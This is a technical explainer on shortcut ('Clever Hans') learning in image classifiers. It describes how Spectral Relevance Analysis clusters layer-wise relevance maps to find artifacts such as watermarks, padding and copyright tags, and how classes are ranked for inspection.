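# Finding and correcting shortcut strategies by clustering relevance maps

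## Shortcut learning, relevance maps and the need to analyse them in bulk

A neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to identify the hospital a scan came from with near-perfect accuracy, using clues such as a metal token that appeared on one hospital's scans. It combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital to make reasonably good predictions while learning little about the disease.

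The case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which tested such networks across hospital systems with 158,323 X-rays from three institutions. It is now a standard example of shortcut learning. A shortcut is a way of predicting that works on the training data because of a correlation irrelevant to the task. The feature it relies on, here the token, is called an artifact, or a confounder if it is a graded property such as brightness. Since 2019, researchers have tried to find shortcuts by examining which parts of each image a model uses, over thousands of images at once, and then to make the model ignore the artifact.

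The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines shortcuts relative to a task. Whoever sets the task decides which input features are relevant. Any correlation between another feature and the label is spurious, and a shortcut exists when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The survey's example is a classifier that should tell waterbirds from landbirds by the bird's appearance but uses the background instead. If the task were to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background would be relevant and using the plumage would be the shortcut. Some spurious correlations exist in the world (waterbirds spend their time near water), and others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

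Ordinary training does nothing to discourage this. It rewards correct labels on the training images, and a metal token is much easier to learn than the appearance of an infected lung.

### Clever Hans and the test set

Researchers often call shortcuts "Clever Hans" strategies, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, tapping out his answers with a hoof. *Clever Hans*, by Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who examined him, describes showing the horse cards with numbers on them. Hans gave the right answer 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number, but only 8% of the time when nobody present knew it. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders, and Hans got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the correct number.

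An audience could have watched Hans for years without finding this out as long as every questioner knew the answers, because the cue would have been there whatever the question.

A test set usually contains the same shortcuts as the training set, because standard practice is to split one collection of images at random into the two sets. Whatever correlates with the label in one then also does so in the other. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of this kind, but fell to random guessing once position no longer indicated the answer. At least three rules solve the original test (go by shape, count the white pixels, go by position), so even a perfect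 score on it doesn't show which one a network has learned.

Testing a model on data from another source can help reveal shortcuts. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models that did well on held-out X-rays from their own dataset lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. The researchers had expected a dataset from a single region to be safer, but they found the same kind of drop when they trained on one. However, a second source of data isn't always available, and a drop in performance does not identify the feature that caused it.

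### Groups and group accuracies

The damage is easy to measure once each image has an artifact label, which records whether it contains the artifact. Each combination of class and artifact label defines a group of images. The table below uses an invented test set of 2,000 scans, half of them with pneumonia. A token appears on 98% of the pneumonia scans and 2% of the healthy ones.

| Group | Scans | Correct | Accuracy |
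|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, token | 980 | 979 | 99.9% |
| Pneumonia, no token | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Healthy, token | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Healthy, no token | 980 | 979 | 99.9% |

Overall accuracy is 1,960 out of 2,000, or 98%. Average group accuracy, the mean of the four figures in the last column, is about 52%, barely better than a coin toss. Worst group accuracy is the lowest of the four, 5%. The two groups of 20 are the minority groups, in which the usual correlation does not hold, and together they carry only 2% of the weight in overall accuracy.

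If minority groups make up a share *m* of the test set, a model that uses only the token has an overall accuracy of 1 − *m*. This useless model therefore appears better when the artifact tracks the class more closely. Its average group accuracy stays at 50% and its worst-group accuracy at zero, whatever *m* is.

Real networks come close to the invented one. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained image classifiers on several datasets with the same 98-to-2 split. One dataset consists of synthetic pictures in which the brightness of a small square decides the class and the brightness of the background correlates with it. The network reached 97.5% accuracy on the validation images (held-out images for choosing between versions of a model), but its accuracy averaged 49.7% across the groups and was zero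 in the worst one. Another dataset, Camelyon17, contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases, and the colour of the stain differs between the two hospitals that supplied them. The network scored 99.0% on the validation images but 55.3% on a test set with equally large groups, and 9.2% on the worst group in that test set.

Group accuracies also have weaknesses. Each validation set had 200 images, so a minority group held only two and its accuracy could only be 0, 50 or 100%. On Camelyon17 this gave a validation average of 75%, far above the 55.3% on the balanced test set, which had 1,700 images per group. Accuracy on the training images doesn't help either. Both networks scored 100% in every training group, because a network can memorise eight unusual images. If the artifact occurs in only one class, a group is empty and has no accuracy until someone adds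 the artifact to images of the other class. Data with an artifact added on purpose are called poisoned data.

Wrong artifact labels also cause problems, and Pfungst faced a similar one with the horse Hans. The blinders Hans's owner first supplied were too small, so in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans got 72% of those right. The owner counted them as "not seen", which raises the score without sight of the questioner from 24% to about 53% and makes the visual cue look much less important than it was.

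### Relevance maps

Artifacts can be labelled only if somebody knows what they are. When nobody does, researchers can look for them by examining the model. A relevance map, or heatmap, scores every pixel of an image by how much it contributed to one prediction. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) computes its maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output score back through its layers to the pixels.

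The idea is one of sharing out. Every neuron receives some relevance from the layer above and hands all of it down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ (typically the activation of $i$ times the weight of the connection), and $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the share of $R_j$ assigned to neuron $i$.

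For example, suppose a neuron has three inputs with activations 2, 1 and 4 and weights 3, 2 and 0.5. Their contributions are 6, 2 and 2, which add up to 10. If the neuron has a relevance of 5, the inputs get 3, 1 and 1. The third input has the largest activation but gets a small share because its weight is small. If an input feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of what it gets from each.

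The three shares sum to the 5 that came in, and the same holds at every neuron, so the scores of all the pixels sum to the output of the network:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

If the score for "pneumonia" is 10 and the relevance of the token's pixels adds up to 7, then 70% of the score came from the token. A pixel can also have negative relevance, which means it counted against the class. Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs with a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. In one photograph of an unsmiling person with a bold watermark, the mouth counted towards "not smiling" and the watermark counted against it.

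A relevance map shows which pixels influenced a prediction, but not which of their properties mattered. High relevance across a piece of tissue could come from the shape of the cells or the colour of the stain, since both occupy the same pixels. LRP can also stop at a hidden layer and score each hidden unit, where such properties are often better separated. An algorithm can compare these hidden-layer maps even though a person can't read them by eye.

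### Shortcut artifacts and backdoors

Artifacts can also get into a training set through sabotage. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, to a few training images and changes their labels to a target class. The network learns to predict that class whenever the trigger appears, regardless of what else the image shows. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats the trigger as one more irrelevant feature that correlates with a label, which makes a backdoor a kind of shortcut. This definition is reasonable, but it obscures a difference that matters a lot for detecting backdoors.

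Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, use the term "Clever Hans artifact" only for an artifact that occurs naturally, without any change to the labels, in images of one or a few classes, alongside valid features of the class. They contrast this with a backdoor, using handwritten digits as an example. In the shortcut version, some of the zeros are blue, no other digits are, and the blue zeros are still labelled "zero". In the backdoor version, the blue digits come from every class except the target class, zero, and all of them are labelled "zero". Only colour connects a blue seven with that label, so the network has to let colour override shape.

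A natural artifact appears alongside real features of the class, so it influences the model less than an attacker's artifact does. It is also harder to find. A search for images that don't fit their class has a fair chance of finding the blue seven labelled "zero", but a blue zero does fit its class. However, images with a natural artifact are still in the dataset after training and can be analysed, while an attacker's images are usually gone.

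### Why single maps and named concepts miss unknown shortcuts

Looking at a few relevance maps can reveal an artifact that is common and conspicuous. A rarer artifact is easy to miss, because the model can look sensible on images that don't contain it. If an artifact appears in 1% of a class's images, someone who reads 20 maps at random will miss it about 82% of the time, and needs to read roughly 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. ImageNet, a standard benchmark, has a thousand classes, so checking every class this way would mean reading about 300,000 maps.

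An examiner can also look at a map that shows an artifact and fail to notice it. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps by hand for all 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, and missed a shortcut in their own network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use that padding as evidence of an aeroplane, which the researchers discovered only through an automated analysis of the maps. An examiner who expects to find wings will mostly look at wings, and Anders and colleagues point out that reading maps generally depends on the examiner's perception and knowledge of the field.

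Other methods measure how strongly the model as a whole responds to a given concept. They usually use concept activation vectors, which represent a concept as a direction in a layer's activations. These vectors work very well for confirming a suspected shortcut, but someone must first suspect it and collect examples of the concept. Hardly anyone would have thought to test whether an aeroplane classifier was sensitive to padding.

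Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, is meant to address both problems. It computes a relevance map for every image of interest and clusters the maps by similarity, so a person can look at a few clusters instead of thousands of maps and doesn't need to guess beforehand what the maps will show. The person still has to judge whether a cluster reflects a shortcut or a legitimate way of recognising the class, because that depends on what the task was meant to be. If it is a shortcut, cluster membership provides artifact labels that correction methods can use. One option is Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that Anders and colleagues built on SpRAy, which models the artifact and uses that model to make the network insensitive to it. A shortcut that the clustering misses goes uncorrected, and bad labels can lead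 a correction to suppress the wrong thing. The last step is to test the corrected network on images in which the usual correlation is broken, and to measure any loss of performance on all the others.

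## Clustering relevance maps step by step

SpRAy groups the relevance maps with spectral clustering, a standard method that links each item to the items most like it and then looks for parts of the network with few links between them. Later versions mostly change the settings of Lapuschkin and colleagues' original procedure.

### Making the maps comparable

The analyst starts by choosing a class, say "horse", and collecting the images with this label, so that every relevance map explains the same output of the network. If the maps of all classes were clustered together, the clusters would mostly separate horses from buses, and the different ways of recognising a horse would be hard to see.

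The next step is to compute a relevance map for each image. *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* (Anders, Marinč et al., 2019) always explains the score for the true label, so even an image that the network misclassified has a map of the evidence for its true class.

The basic LRP rule gives noisy maps in deep networks. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 1 has two inputs that contribute 5 and −4.9. The contributions sum to 0.1, so the inputs receive relevances of 50 and −49. A common remedy, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to the denominator. A constant of 0.1 reduces the relevances to 25 and −24.5, but they now sum to 0.5, so half of the neuron's relevance is lost. Another variant, the γ-rule, gives extra weight to positive contributions. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes using different rules in different layers as best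 practice, since a single rule throughout gave poor maps.

The maps then have to be the same size. Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a 20 × 20 grid over each map and added up the relevance in each cell (sum pooling), which left 400 numbers per map. One of their two models was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image classifier that uses statistics of small patches instead of a deep neural network. It accepted images of any shape, so its maps needed resizing in any case.

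Pooling also makes the comparison faster and more tolerant of small shifts. If two maps each have all their relevance on a single pixel, and those pixels are next to each other, a pixel-by-pixel comparison finds the maps as different as if the pixels were in opposite corners. After pooling, both pixels usually fall into the same cell, which makes the maps identical. The size of the grid doesn't seem to matter much, as Lapuschkin and colleagues got qualitatively the same results with grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50. The ImageNet preprint left out pooling because all its maps measured 224 × 224 pixels, and it still found shortcuts.

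### Building the similarity graph

SpRAy now measures the distance between each pair of maps. It originally used the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding cells. An ImageNet class with 1,300 training images requires about 845,000 distances.

Most of these are of no further use, because SpRAy only keeps track of which maps are closest to each other. It links every map to its *k* nearest neighbours:

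$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if map } j \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of map } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Nearest-neighbour links aren't always mutual. An unusual map still has *k* nearest neighbours, but each of them may have *k* other maps closer to it. Lapuschkin and colleagues give a link full weight if it exists in either direction. The ImageNet preprint averages the two directions, so a one-sided link has a weight of 0.5.

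Spectral clustering can also use a graded weight. A common one is the Gaussian similarity,

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert r_i - r_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $r_i$ is map *i* written as a list of numbers. The weight is 1 for identical maps and falls towards zero as they grow apart, at a speed set by σ. A good value of σ depends on how large the distances are, which differs between classes and models, whereas "ten nearest neighbours" means the same thing everywhere. SpRAy's links of 0 or 1 do throw away information about how close two neighbours are. That loss appears to be small, since Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried weighting the links by distance and saw only slight changes in the eigenvalues.

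### Why small eigenvalues count clusters

The number of clusters comes from a matrix called the graph Laplacian. To form it, SpRAy adds up the weights of each map's links, which gives the map's degree, and puts the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix *D* that is zero everywhere else. *W* is the matrix of all the weights:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}, \qquad L = D - W, \qquad L_{\text{sym}} = D^{-1/2} L \, D^{-1/2}$$

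SpRAy uses the normalised version, $L_{\text{sym}}$, because its eigenvalues are comparable between classes with different numbers of images.

To see what the eigenvalues have to do with clusters, assign a number $f_i$ to every map and add up how much these numbers differ across the links:

$$f^\top L_{\text{sym}} f = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \left( \frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}} \right)^2$$

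The smallest eigenvalue is the lowest value this sum can take for any assignment of length 1 (one whose squared numbers add up to 1). The second eigenvalue is the lowest value among such assignments at right angles to the one that gives the first, and so on. The first eigenvalue is always zero, because the terms in the brackets can all be made equal across the whole graph.

If the graph has two pieces with no links between them, each piece can have its own value and the penalty is still zero, so two eigenvalues are zero. Three separate pieces give three zero eigenvalues. Real maps rarely form completely separate groups, but if only a few weak links connect two groups, giving the groups different values adds only a small penalty, and the second eigenvalue is close to zero. Splitting a tightly linked group adds a large penalty because it cuts many strong links. The number of eigenvalues near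 zero is therefore the number of groups that are only weakly linked to each other.

Here is the smallest useful example. Six maps form two triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6, in which every link has a weight of 1. A link with a weight of 0.1 joins map 3 to map 4. Maps 3 and 4 therefore have a degree of 2.1 and the other four have a degree of 2. The eigenvalues of $L_{\text{sym}}$ are approximately

$$0, \quad 0.031, \quad 1.452, \quad 1.5, \quad 1.5, \quad 1.516$$

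The large jump after the second eigenvalue, called the eigengap, indicates two clusters. Without the weak link, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5.

The value of 0.031 can be checked roughly by hand. Let the terms in the brackets be *c* for the first triangle and −*c* for the second. Only the weak link then joins unequal terms, so the total is 0.1 × (2*c*)², or 0.4*c*². For the assignment to have length 1, *c*² must be 1 divided by the sum of the degrees, 12.2, which makes the total 0.033. The best assignment lowers this to 0.031 by moving the values for maps 3 and 4 slightly closer together.

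That best assignment is the second eigenvector, and together with the first it gives each map two coordinates:

| Map | Degree | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.405 | 0.414 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.405 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.415 | 0.397 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.415 | −0.397 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.405 | −0.414 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.405 | −0.414 |

These coordinates are the spectral embedding. The first column is nearly constant, and the sign of the second shows which triangle a map belongs to.

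Eigengaps become harder to identify as clusters overlap. Lapuschkin and colleagues show this with points drawn from four bell-shaped distributions centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the four smallest eigenvalues are exactly zero. At 0.4, they are no longer all zero, but a clear jump still follows the fourth. At 0.8, the distributions overlap so much that no distinct gap remains.

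In the real data, the second eigenvalue for most PASCAL VOC classes is already well above zero and the following ones rise in even steps, which suggests a single cloud of maps. The Fisher vector classifier's "horse" maps have clear gaps after both the third and the fourth eigenvalue, so even a strongly clustered class doesn't always give one clear number of clusters. A real pattern can also fail to show up as a gap. The same classifier used plain, empty background in the upper part of a picture as evidence for "aeroplane", and this was easier to see in a plot of the maps than in the eigenvalues.

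### Clustering and plotting the embedding

SpRAy then assigns each map to a cluster by running a clustering algorithm, usually *k*-means, on the spectral embedding. *k*-means places a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. In the six-map example, it would separate the triangles immediately. Row 5 of the embedding corresponds to map 5 and image 5, so each map's cluster label also applies to its image.

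*k*-means could also run directly on the relevance maps, but it works best on compact, roughly round clusters. A strategy may instead produce a long chain of maps, each similar to the next but with quite different ends, as could happen when a watermark's position drifts from picture to picture. The nearest-neighbour graph connects the maps in such a chain, and the spectral embedding then places them close together.

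The last step, plotting the embedding, is optional. An embedding with many coordinates can't be plotted directly, so SpRAy reduces it to two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP. Both methods are designed to keep near neighbours close together, but they preserve other structure less faithfully, so the distance between two far-apart clusters in the plot means little.

Lapuschkin and colleagues made these plots from the similarity graph. In their ImageNet preprint, Anders and colleagues used the spectral embedding as the input instead and found that differently labelled clusters overlapped much less. UMAP gave nearly the same picture as t-SNE, but its clusters were somewhat tighter and further apart. Using the spectral embedding makes the plots easier to read, but the cluster labels and the plotted positions then come from the same coordinates, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence that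 the clusters are real.

### Why the maps and not the images

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared clustering relevance maps with the simpler method of clustering the images themselves, using both video games and photographs.

They recorded about 95 seconds of play by neural networks trained on two Atari games, Breakout and Video Pinball. They clustered the screen frames and, separately, the relevance maps for the networks' chosen actions. The frames gave many eigenvalues near zero, which means they formed many small clusters. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, these clusters were mostly short stretches of play. The wall wears away gradually, so a frame looks most like the frames just before and after it.

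The relevance maps of the Breakout game had only two eigenvalues near zero, followed by two large gaps. The biggest cluster covered the early part of the game, when the wall was mostly intact. A smaller, clearly separate cluster came from the end, when the network had dug a tunnel through the bricks and sent the ball above the wall, where it scores quickly.

In Video Pinball, three eigenvalues were very close to zero, although the gap after them was smaller than in Breakout. The clusters divided the game much as a person would describe it. For about 30% of the recording, the network steered the ball towards a target at the top right, which the ball had to pass four times to gain an extra ball. For another 50%, it moved the ball up and down through a target at the top left, and the relevance maps from this part formed two clusters, one with the ball high and one with the ball low.

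This evidence comes from one recording per game, judged by eye, and successive video frames are especially hard to cluster by appearance. The PASCAL VOC horse photographs are stronger evidence because Lapuschkin and colleagues could compare two models on the same pictures. Some of the photographs have a copyright tag near the bottom edge. The Fisher vector classifier relied on this tag, and its relevance maps for the tagged pictures formed separate clusters. The photographs themselves formed one cloud, as did the relevance maps of a deep network, which largely ignored the tag.

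Clustering the photographs missed the tag because it covers so few pixels. A tag that takes up 4 of the 400 grid cells is only 1% of the picture, so it has almost no influence on which pictures look alike. But if those four cells hold 70% of the relevance, they dominate the comparison between relevance maps. The deep network's result is just as useful, since the tag was in its input too. Clusters of relevance maps reflect what a model uses, so an artifact that is in the data but doesn't affect the model shouldn't produce a cluster.

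The aeroplane photographs formed two uninformative clusters, one of planes against a clear blue sky and one of planes on the ground. The deep network's relevance maps also had a cluster of pictures with blue sky, but these were grouped because their relevance lay on the padding along the top and bottom borders. The clusters of photographs alone would have looked like a natural division between flying and parked aeroplanes.

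### Choosing the settings

Relevance maps can be clustered at the pixels or at a layer of hidden units. Pixel maps are easier to read and suit artifacts that stay in one place, such as borders and watermarks. An artifact that changes its position or appearance is often easier to group by the relevance of hidden units. Anders and colleagues added clustering by hidden units in 2020, when they revised their preprint as *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. In their analysis of VGG-16, a widely used image network, the "mountain bike" class separated best at the pixels, and images in the most distinct cluster had a grey border and a watermark. The "swimming trunks" class separated best at an intermediate layer, where one cluster consisted of pictures of bare male torsos.

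A convolutional layer, the standard building block of image networks, has many channels, each of which responds to one kind of feature at every position in the image. Adding up a channel's relevance over all positions gives one number per channel. This keeps the kind of feature but discards its location, which is helpful for a logo that may appear anywhere but unhelpful for padding that appears only at the edge. The analyst also has to pick a layer, and it is sensible to try several because the best one varies by class.

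**Colour.** LRP assigns separate relevance to the red, green and blue values of each pixel in a colour image. The ImageNet preprint adds these together, which keeps the maps small and works for artifacts with a recognisable shape or position, but can hide an artifact that is a colour. Under the basic LRP rule, a pure blue pixel has relevance only in its blue channel, while a white pixel can have some in all three, yet their totals may well be the same. This is why Anders and colleagues kept the channels separate when they tested SpRAy on coloured digits for the 2020 version.

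**Distance measure.** Euclidean distance compares two maps position by position, so it can split one artifact into several clusters if the artifact appears in different places. Lapuschkin and colleagues got two clusters for the copyright tag on the horse photographs, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The split does little harm if someone notices that the clusters belong together.

In the ImageNet preprint, Anders and colleagues adopted the Gromov–Wasserstein distance as a more flexible alternative to the Euclidean distance. An ordinary Wasserstein distance treats relevance like a pile of earth and measures how much work it takes to reshape one pile into another. A small shift in position therefore counts as a small difference, but rotated shapes still match badly. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares only the internal layout of the two maps. To compute it, Anders and colleagues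 take the strongest pixels in each image until they have 99% of the total relevance, measure the distances among these pixels, and look for the matching between two images under which these distances agree best. Moving, rotating or mirroring a shape doesn't change the distances within it, so it doesn't change the result.

Besides taking more computing time, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance ignores where a mark is in the image. This is a drawback when position is the main reason for suspicion, as with a mark that always sits in the bottom left corner. Euclidean distance therefore seems the better default for watermarks and padding. The 2026 software paper also mentions the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in two images instead of individual pixels.

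**Number of neighbours.** Too few neighbours break the graph into fragments unrelated to the model's strategies, while too many create links between groups that should be separate. As a rule of thumb, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the natural logarithm of the number of images. This gives 8 for 1,300 images after rounding up, but Anders and colleagues got more consistent groups with 10, and higher numbers made little or no difference.

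Rare artifacts can be missed if *k* is too large. If only five images in a class have a certain watermark, each of their maps has at most four neighbours that share it. With *k* set to 10, at least six of each map's links must go to maps of images without the watermark, so the group may not stand out, however similar its members are.

**Number of eigenvectors.** There are as many eigenvectors as maps, and most of them describe small differences within clusters. In the six-map example, a third coordinate would only distinguish the two joined maps from the other four. The ImageNet preprint keeps 32 eigenvectors, and computing only these reduces the work by a factor of roughly 40 for a class of 1,300 images. The example pipeline in the software paper uses eight. Keeping too few can merge a small cluster with a larger one, so it is probably safer to keep some extra when looking for rare strategies.

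**Clustering algorithm.** *k*-means requires the number of clusters in advance and assigns every map to one of them, including maps that fit nowhere. The usual way to handle the first problem is to run it with many different numbers of clusters; the ImageNet preprint tries every number from 2 to 30. DBSCAN and its successor HDBSCAN find dense regions, determine the number of clusters automatically and leave stray maps unassigned. This suits a small, tight group of watermarked pictures next to a large, loose group, though the analyst still has to set what counts as dense. Agglomerative clustering starts with each map as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest clusters, so the analyst can see how small clusters combine into larger ones.

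No setting is best for every artifact, and in experiments with deliberately planted artifacts, some combinations of settings missed shortcuts that the model did use. Trying several combinations makes a miss less likely but also produces more meaningless clusters. A group that appears under several settings deserves more trust than one that appears once. To compare whole classes without reading every spectrum, Anders and colleagues compute a separability score from the clusterings.

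### Software and what the analyst sees

Three open-source Python packages by Anders, Neumann and colleagues cover the whole procedure. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, a 2021 preprint, presented the packages, and *PLOS ONE* published the full description in January 2026. They report that the packages have been used to analyze millions of ImageNet images.

The first package, Zennit, computes the relevance maps for networks written in PyTorch, a deep learning library. PyTorch sends gradients backwards through a network during training. Zennit attaches a function to each layer that replaces the gradient with relevance, so users don't have to rewrite the network. It comes with ready-made combinations of LRP rules. One of them uses the ε-rule in fully connected layers, the γ-rule in convolutional layers and, in the first layer, a rule that takes into account the highest and lowest possible pixel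 values.

LRP can produce different relevance maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function if they divide the computation differently between layers. Many networks contain layers that only rescale the previous layer's output. Zennit temporarily merges these into their neighbours before it computes the maps, which improves the result. According to Anders and colleagues, Captum, another PyTorch package, supports only the ε-rule and cannot assign different rules to different layers.

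CoRelAy, the second package, runs the steps from pooling to plotting as a pipeline, and the analyst can replace any step. It saves intermediate results, so switching from *k*-means to HDBSCAN doesn't require recomputing the distances. The published example clusters the embedding with *k*-means for every number of clusters from 2 to 20 and adds a t-SNE plot. One ordinary machine is usually enough even for ImageNet, because each class is clustered separately and is a fairly small problem.

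The analyst then looks at the results in the third package, ViRelAy, which runs in a web browser. Most of the screen is a plot with one point per image, coloured by cluster. Menus above it select the class, the clustering and the type of plot. A chart of the eigenvalues and a list of the clusters with their image counts appear next to the plot. Hovering over a point brings up its image, and selecting a group of points displays their images in a row at the bottom. The row can show the original images, their relevance maps, or the relevance in colour over a grey copy of each image. The analyst can save a selection to a file or share it as a link.

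According to its entry on Ecosyste.ms, an online index of open-source software, ViRelAy works only with images and requires relevance maps of the same shape as the images. Maps of hidden layers don't have that shape, but clusters computed from them are stored in a separate file, so it should be possible to load the clusters and view them alongside ordinary pixel maps.

As a demonstration, Anders and colleagues repeated the analysis of the Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC. The plot for "bird" is one even cloud. The plot for "horse" has a large cloud and several small islands, one of them shaped like a drop. Selecting some points in the drop brings up a row of horse photographs, all with a copyright notice along the bottom. When the relevance is laid over the photographs, most of the colour is on the notice and little is on the horse. The photographs in the other islands have slightly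 different copyright notices. Anders and colleagues knew about the notices beforehand, so the demonstration tests how easy a shortcut is to see in ViRelAy. It gives little evidence of how often an analyst would recognise an unfamiliar one.

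## Ranking classes and deciding whether a cluster is a shortcut

Lapuschkin and colleagues could read the eigenvalue plots for PASCAL VOC one at a time because it has only 20 classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an analyst comparing the input pixels with four hidden layers would have 5,000 plots to read, many without a clear gap. Anders and colleagues therefore compute a single separability score, τ, for each class and start with the classes that score highest.

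### The separability score

τ is based on Fisher discriminant analysis, an old statistical method for finding the directions in which groups of points differ most. Here the points are the relevance maps in the spectral embedding, and the groups are the clusters that the clustering algorithm found. The method compares how far the maps lie from the centre of their own cluster with how far the cluster centres lie from the centre of the whole class:

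$$S_w = \sum_c \sum_{i \in c} (y_i - \mu_c)(y_i - \mu_c)^\top, \qquad S_b = \sum_c n_c (\mu_c - \mu)(\mu_c - \mu)^\top$$

$S_w$ is the within-cluster scatter and $S_b$ the between-cluster scatter. The position of map *i* in the embedding is $y_i$, cluster *c* has $n_c$ maps with mean $\mu_c$, and $\mu$ is the mean of all the maps. Along a direction *v*, the separation is

$$J(v) = \frac{v^\top S_b \, v}{v^\top S_w \, v}$$

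and Fisher discriminant analysis looks for directions that make this ratio as large as possible. The ratio is high if the clusters are tight and far apart. τ averages the separation over several clusterings of the same class.

In one dimension there is only one direction, so the ratio is the between-cluster sum of squares divided by the within-cluster sum of squares. Suppose class A has six maps at positions 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. With two clusters, the cluster means are 1 and 9 and the overall mean is 5. The within-cluster scatter is 1 + 0 + 1 for each cluster, or 4 in total. The between-cluster scatter is 3 × 4² for each cluster, or 96 in total, which gives a ratio of 24. Class B has six maps evenly spaced from 0 to 5.

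| Class | Clusters | Within | Between | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2 / 8, 9, 10 | 4 | 96 | 24 |
| A | 0, 1, 2 / 8, 9 / 10 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 39 |
| B | 0, 1, 2 / 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| B | 0, 1 / 2, 3 / 4, 5 | 1.5 | 16 | 10.7 |

Averaging the two clusterings gives 31.5 for class A and 7.0 for class B. Class B has no real clusters, but its score isn't zero because *k*-means always divides the data. The ratio also rises with the number of clusters, since smaller clusters are tighter. A score therefore means little by itself and is comparable only between classes that went through the same set of clusterings. Averaging avoids having to guess the right number of clusters for each class.

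A rare artifact does not necessarily get a low score, even though the between-cluster scatter weights each cluster by its size. At the same distance, a group of 13 maps in a class of 1,300 counts for about 4% as much as an even split. But every eigenvector has length 1, so an eigenvector that separates 13 maps from the rest places the two groups about five times as far apart as one that splits the class in half. The formula squares distances, so the two effects cancel. A rare artifact can still get a low score if its maps don't form a separate group in the similarity graph.

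### Checking the ranking on ImageNet

To test whether a high τ indicates a shortcut, Anders and colleagues inspected 103 ImageNet classes by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 random ones. A high τ strongly indicated that a class had a shortcut candidate, meaning a cluster in which the model appeared to rely on an artifact, but a low τ did not rule one out.

This makes τ useful for choosing which classes to inspect first, but it isn't safe to skip the remaining classes because of their scores. One likely reason for the misses is that clustering depends on differences between maps. If nearly every image in a class has the same artifact and the network uses it every time, the maps all look alike and form a single cluster, so the class where the model relies most on a shortcut could have an unremarkable score. An artifact that adds a little to each prediction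 alongside valid features could also fail to form a separate cluster.

Nobody knows the true list of ImageNet's shortcuts, so the check relied on reference labels that the researchers assigned by judgement. If they overlooked an artifact, the class counted as clean. Telling the top 20 classes from the bottom 20 is also easier than ranking the ones in between, so the 63 random classes are the fairer part of the test.

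In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus and colleagues (2023) call the whole procedure a complex pipeline and object that the analysis covers only a few spurious features in a subset of 100 classes. The objection about coverage seems fair, because although calculating τ for all of ImageNet takes little compute, a score alone doesn't establish that a class has a shortcut, and about nine in ten classes were not inspected in this analysis.

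### Finding the cluster responsible

To find which cluster to inspect in a class with a high score, Anders and colleagues leave out one cluster at a time and measure how the separability changes. Suppose a class has three clusters: {0, 1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {20, 21, 22}. The ratio is about 116 with all three clusters, 108 without the first, 150 without the second and 3.4 without the third, so the third cluster accounts for almost all of the separation.

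The "swimming trunks" class, for example, had 32 clusters at the intermediate layer where it separated best. The two most separable clusters contained valid images. The third was a shortcut. It consisted of pictures of male upper bodies, and the network was using bare chests as evidence of swimming trunks.

Someone who looked only at the top two clusters would have concluded that the class had no shortcut. Separability measures how distinct a strategy is, so a good strategy can also score highly, for example if a class contains both product photographs and beach scenes. The ranking reduced 32 clusters to three, but a person still had to recognise that only the third was a problem.

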